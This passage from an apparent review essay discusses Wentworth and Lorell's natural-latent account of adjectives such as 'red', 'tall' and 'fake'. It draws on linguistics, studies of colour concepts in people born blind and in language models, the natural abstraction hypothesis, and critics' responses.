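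"Tall" has two problems. First, a small patch of a snowman doesn't show the snowman's height, so height isn't redundant over patches as colour is. A different choice of features might fix this. Any full view of the snowman shows its height, so height could be a natural latent over views at different moments, much like the teacup's shape in the June example.

The second problem is that "tall" doesn't mean any particular height. Partee compares a really tall snowman built by a two-year-old with a really tall one built by a group of linguistics students. The noun is the same, but most people will imagine a different height for each. So conditioning on the noun isn't enough, and the speaker and listener must also share a standard of comparison. Partee follows Kamp in suggesting that "tall" may be intersective after all, but vague and dependent on context. If so, the proposal could supply the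 height, but the standard would have to come from some other theory.

"Fake" is harder to fit in because, on the traditional view, a fake gun isn't a gun, so "fake" doesn't pick out a subset of guns. Partee argues that it does, because people stretch the noun to include imitations. Otherwise it would make no sense to ask whether a gun is real or fake, and the word "real" would always be redundant. Part of her evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can move some adjectives away from their nouns. The words for "counterfeit" and "imaginary" can move, like ordinary adjectives, but those for "alleged" and "potential" can't.

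In *Keeping fake simple*, Guerrini defends the traditional view. He proposes that a fake gun is something that isn't a gun but is meant to resemble one. He tests this definition by applying the word twice. A fake fake gun could be a real gun, such as an airsoft gun built to fire real bullets, or something that isn't a gun, such as a cake shaped like a famous toy gun. His definition allows both, and he argues that Partee's account doesn't handle such cases properly.

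The proposal for adjectives has trouble whichever of them is right. Fake guns and fake lawyers have no look or texture in common, and as Guerrini points out, "fake" doesn't name a set of things that one could intersect with the set of lawyers. If he is right about intention, an object can be fake without any patch of it showing this. The meaning of "fake" seems to be an operation that takes one concept and returns another, but a natural latent over an object's features doesn't take a concept as input. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to cover every adjective, and the omission isn't serious in a rough post. But properties of objects can be at most part of an account of adjectives.

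### Where a shared feature comes from

One of the two comments under *Interoperable High Level Structures* points to a physical difference between objects and features. An object, such as a cup, has energy barriers that hold it in its current state. Its features may come from the object itself or from something outside it, and it can have many at once. Features therefore pose a source separation problem that objects don't. The term comes from signal processing, where a typical task is to recover individual voices from a recording of several people talking at once.

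A white car under a red lamp illustrates the problem. Every patch of the car looks red, and the redness is a natural latent over the patches, yet the car is white. The two conditions identify what the patches have in common, whether it comes from the paint or the lamp. People usually distinguish the two, and they normally use "red" to describe the paint. One could add views of the car under other lamps to the features, but would then have to explain why minds choose that wider set.

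The commenter added that the neat picture of objects holds only for simple objects. With people, computer files or organisations, most of the interesting behaviour comes from features that originate elsewhere. Remembering how well each kind of feature tends to last or spread may be enough to predict such features, but changing them usually requires finding their source.

The other commenter suggested one way a mind might find it. Textures that stand out in a scene usually come from one object or one kind of object. In a landscape, the angular texture is mountains, the puffy one is clouds and the fluffy one is trees. The commenter noted that the world didn't have to be like this, since very different things could often have had similar textures. Where the rule holds, a mind can use it to trace many features back to their sources, though it wouldn't help with the red lamp, which tints everything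 in the scene.

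## Adjectives, the senses and the natural abstraction hypothesis, August 2024 to 2026

### Properties that depend on the senses

So far Alice and Bob have had the same senses, but *Interoperable High Level Structures* also considers minds whose senses differ. Almost any mind could use small chunks of an object's physical structure as features, but people seem to rely heavily on features that come from particular human senses, such as colour, texture and sweetness. Redness, for example, is natural over the many small parts of the visual field that light up red when you look at a red object. Someone born blind has no such features, and an alien or an AI system might have very different ones. Wentworth and Lorell therefore tentatively suggest that adjectives tend to be less widely shared than nouns.

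Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to agree more on nouns than on adjectives, because the members of a category have so much in common. A mind would have to "somehow miss a whole big bundle of information" to overlook the difference between two natural categories. A blind person can tell an apple from a lemon by its shape, smell or taste, but cannot perceive the colour of a car with the other senses.

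Two minds can also share a property in part. In a made-up example that isn't in the post, surfaces reflect light in eight equally common ways. An alien can tell all eight apart, while people see four as red and the other four as green. The alien's natural latent over the patches of a car has three bits of entropy, and the human latent has one. Half of the equivalence theorem still holds. The alien could read the human colour off any patch, so its latent, which explains everything the patches have in common, determines that colour. But a person who knows only that the car is red still has two bits of uncertainty about the alien's latent.

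The alien would also find the word harder to learn. A person has two candidates for the meaning of "red", and one example is enough to choose between them. Even if the alien knows that the word covers four of the eight surfaces, it starts with 70 candidates and still has five after three different examples. It could understand "red" from a definition, but it wouldn't pick the word up as a child does.

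The difference doesn't follow grammar closely. "Rainbow" is a noun for something that only sight reveals. Wentworth and Lorell list temperature among the properties tied to human senses. Felt heat is tied to them, since metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature, but temperature itself is a good candidate for a concept that any mind would find. In his 2025 update, John Wentworth gives the example of a gas in a box, whose molecules collide chaotically. After a short time, only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles help predict its motion, whether the predictor is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. "Hot" may therefore be more widely shared than "rainbow". The suggestion about adjectives works better as a claim that the more kinds of sense or instrument reveal a feature, the more minds will have a concept of it.

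This makes the natural abstraction hypothesis a matter of degree. Whether "red" is a natural concept depends on which features the minds in question have, and the answer may differ for "red", "hot" and "apple".

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind live in the same world and speak the same language as sighted people, but they can't see the features over which colour is a natural latent. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. When the researchers asked for a common colour of a banana, nearly all the sighted participants said yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

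The two groups were much closer in how they understood why things have the colours they do. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about objects nobody had ever seen. In one task, the researchers described an imaginary island with green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals, then asked how likely the next object of each kind was to have the same colour. The groups' explanations were similar too. For objects whose colour serves a purpose, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter to visibility.

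According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people also know how colours relate to one another, for example that red is closer to orange than to green. Natural latents are fixed only up to relabelling, so they don't provide this ordering. Language can therefore convey structure that the theory leaves out.

But people can know facts about colour without organising the world by it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables. When asked to sort the same kinds of food into groups, they didn't use colour.

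In Wentworth and Lorell's account, the concept comes before the word, but a blind child has to start with the word "red" and build a concept from what people say. This should be harder, and Campbell, Davis and colleagues found some evidence that it is in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025). They used parents' reports to compare 36 children born blind with 72 sighted children who had the same vocabulary sizes. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Because their vocabularies tended to develop later, the blind children were also older (32 months on average, compared with 24), so the analysis adjusted for age.

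The result fits the theory, but it has simpler explanations. A blind child has fewer occasions to say "blue", and parents may use the word less often with them. The evidence from adults shows that a concept can spread well beyond the people who would have found it themselves, but not that blind people would have arrived at "red" without hearing about it from sighted speakers.

### Colour and other senses in AI models

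AI language models can learn about colour in much the same way, from far more text. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". People had rated patches of colour on a screen, while in the first experiment GPT-4 received only the codes that web pages use to specify exact colours. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with people's. In some cases, people found charts easier to interpret when the colours were chosen using GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that web data contain many such codes close to ordinary words, which gives a model a substitute for seeing colours and words together.

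A model could give the same answers about colours as people do and still represent the colours differently internally. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined this in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, using six small, older models, five of them trained only on text. They gave the models descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", and measured how far apart the internal representations were at each layer. They compared these distances with how different the colours look to people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.2. The match between descriptions in different languages was better, at 0.15 to 0.7. Both scores were highest in the early to middle layers and fell towards the output.

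The low match with human vision is weaker evidence against a shared concept than it seems. The representation of "olive oil" has to encode much more than a shade of green, and all of that information affects the distances between representations. The equivalence theorem also doesn't require the two geometries to match. Trying to read the colour off the representation is a better test, and Loyola and colleagues classified colours with 96.7% accuracy from the layers where the match with vision peaked.

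Colour may be an easy case, since people write about it so much. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features. Some features, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Others measured how much people experience something through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

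| Type of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly tied to senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes in the last two rows came from GPT-4. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features associated with vision, which suggests that training on images helped, although the two models differ in other ways. The pattern fits the idea that concepts converge less when they depend on a body that one of the minds lacks. But part of the gap may close without new senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance.

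Training on images doesn't make models fully match people's colour associations either. For *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people to pick one of 480 colours for words such as "carnation", then tested 162 models that match images with text. The models did well on foods and plants but diverged from people on abstract words, subjective words and popular culture, and often defaulted to the same blue. Some of what sighted people know about colour also comes from language. Most of the Spanish speakers chose yellow for "tractor", probably because of a popular song, although real tractors are more often red or green.

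None of these studies shows what a mind would learn independently of people, and in February 2026 a critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis argued that most evidence of convergence between AI models has this problem. People photograph and write about things that matter to them, at the scale of everyday life. Models that learn from this material would develop similar concepts even if nature favoured none. Adding satellite images and medical scans wouldn't remove the human influence, because people designed the instruments and chose what to record. A model that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics or protein folding might develop concepts with no everyday equivalent. The critic accepts the mathematics of natural latents but doubts that the important concepts will generally meet its conditions.

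This argument is especially strong for "red". Ordinary cameras record light in three colour bands because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so a model trained on photographs gets its colour features from human biology. The argument is weaker for many nouns, such as "river" and "coastline", because radar satellites produce images that show rivers and coastlines without detecting any visible light.

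### Whether language covers every kind of concept

Four days after the post on adjectives, Wentworth and Lorell published *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue based on their working conversations. In it, Wentworth proposes a stronger version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that human concepts fall into a few kinds, which people express with nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases built from them, and that these are the only kinds natural in our world.

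In Wentworth's view, the word "dog" points to something in the mind that is mostly not linguistic, including images and expectations about how dogs behave, so he isn't claiming that people think in words. He also doesn't claim that every concept already has a word. A concept named only in a foreign language is still of a familiar kind, and English speakers could name it if they wanted to. The hypothesis is also compatible with an alien having no concept of red but describing other properties, such as the polarisation of light, the way humans describe red.

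Fluids provide a test because Wentworth and Lorell were studying them separately from their work on words. If the hypothesis is right, the structures that best describe a flowing fluid should be the same kinds of structures that words refer to. An eddy, for example, should have something like a shape and a trajectory, as a teacup does, with allowances for the fact that it isn't rigid. Wentworth says that a natural structure in fluid flow that matched no kind of word or short phrase would "pretty directly" disprove this version of the hypothesis.

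The test is hard to apply because people can find a phrase to describe almost anything. The hypothesis rules something out only if there is a mathematical account of what each kind of word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell had just offered two accounts for adjectives and were unsure about both.

Wentworth and Lorell discuss two ways the hypothesis could fail, one of which is that the world contains natural kinds of concept that human minds lack. Wentworth thinks this is unlikely, because evolution should have equipped people to use them, but he concedes that major changes such as humans or AI taking over the world could make new kinds natural. The argument from evolution is most convincing for things that affected our ancestors' survival. It gives much less reason to expect that people have every kind of concept needed to understand turbulence or quantum mechanics.

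The other possibility is that people already use kinds of concept that language can't point to. Wentworth replies that people have put enormous effort into describing their inner lives, so it would be strange if they had missed a whole kind of concept that was natural and therefore communicable. If the missing kind isn't natural, the theory doesn't imply that people could communicate it. But as Lorell points out, the natural abstraction hypothesis fails if human concepts are unnatural in important ways.

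One commenter imagined a language in which every noun and adjective carries a marker for how long the description is likely to stay true. The idea is based on Lyapunov time, a measure of how quickly a chaotic system becomes unpredictable. The commenter thought the concept was fundamental to reality but that such a language would be incredibly hard to learn and would never catch on. This suggests that a concept can be natural without being easy for people to use, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since "Lyapunov time" is an ordinary noun phrase.

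A word's part of speech is also an unreliable guide to the kind of concept it expresses. Igbo, a language of Nigeria, has only about eight adjectives, and many languages express properties mainly with verbs or nouns. Linguists disagree about whether any language has no adjectives at all.

### What followed, and the critics

The work on adjectives was ultimately meant to help with AI interpretability, but attempts to apply natural latents have gone slowly. Before writing about adjectives, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network. It didn't work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because they learned so little from it. By December 2024, they had also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, with no notable results.

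In the 2025 update, Wentworth says their main focus is no longer natural latents. He still thinks it reasonable to call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. They show which information has to pass from one part of a system to another, but much less about how to represent it, and little about the laws that relate high-level variables. The question of how to represent information also affects adjectives, since a single latent can combine a car's colour, gloss and temperature. Wentworth and Lorell seem to have published nothing further on adjectives, which the update doesn't mention.

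One critic who commented on the update accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had criticised in the followers of Aristotle. The critic thought the result was too simple and "probably basically useless", and recommended studying particular words in detail, then similar words, and only gradually generalising. The critic also thought their early posts lumped together objects, such as a particular tree, and concepts, such as "tree". Formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic, treats that distinction as elementary.

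The complaint about examples is fair to the work on adjectives, which relies on a handful of cases and has trouble with words as common as "tall". The complaint about objects and concepts is partly out of date, because the critic had stopped following the research in detail in summer 2024, and the August post explicitly distinguishes the redness of one car from redness in general.

The same critic doubted that concepts such as love and humour would be natural for an AI system, because they depend on how a mind is built. The objection extends Wentworth and Lorell's own worry about the senses, though both examples are nouns rather than adjectives.

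A second commenter agreed that the theory covers only "extremely toy cases" and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since a great many ideas go into both. The commenter guessed that 10,000 people had contributed about as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first critic strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth's general thinking about AI alignment very highly, but was unsure whether his mathematics was useful.

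Unlike the proposal for adjectives, the logical approach allows for the standard of comparison that "tall" needs. Towards_Keeperhood (2025), in *Introduction to Representing Sentences as Logical Statements*, treats an attribute as a relation between an object and a value, so "Alice has a gray cat" links the cat to the value "gray". For words like "young", the value is relative to a reference group, such as the students at a university. But this approach takes the values themselves for granted and doesn't explain why two people would have the same ones, as natural latents are meant to.
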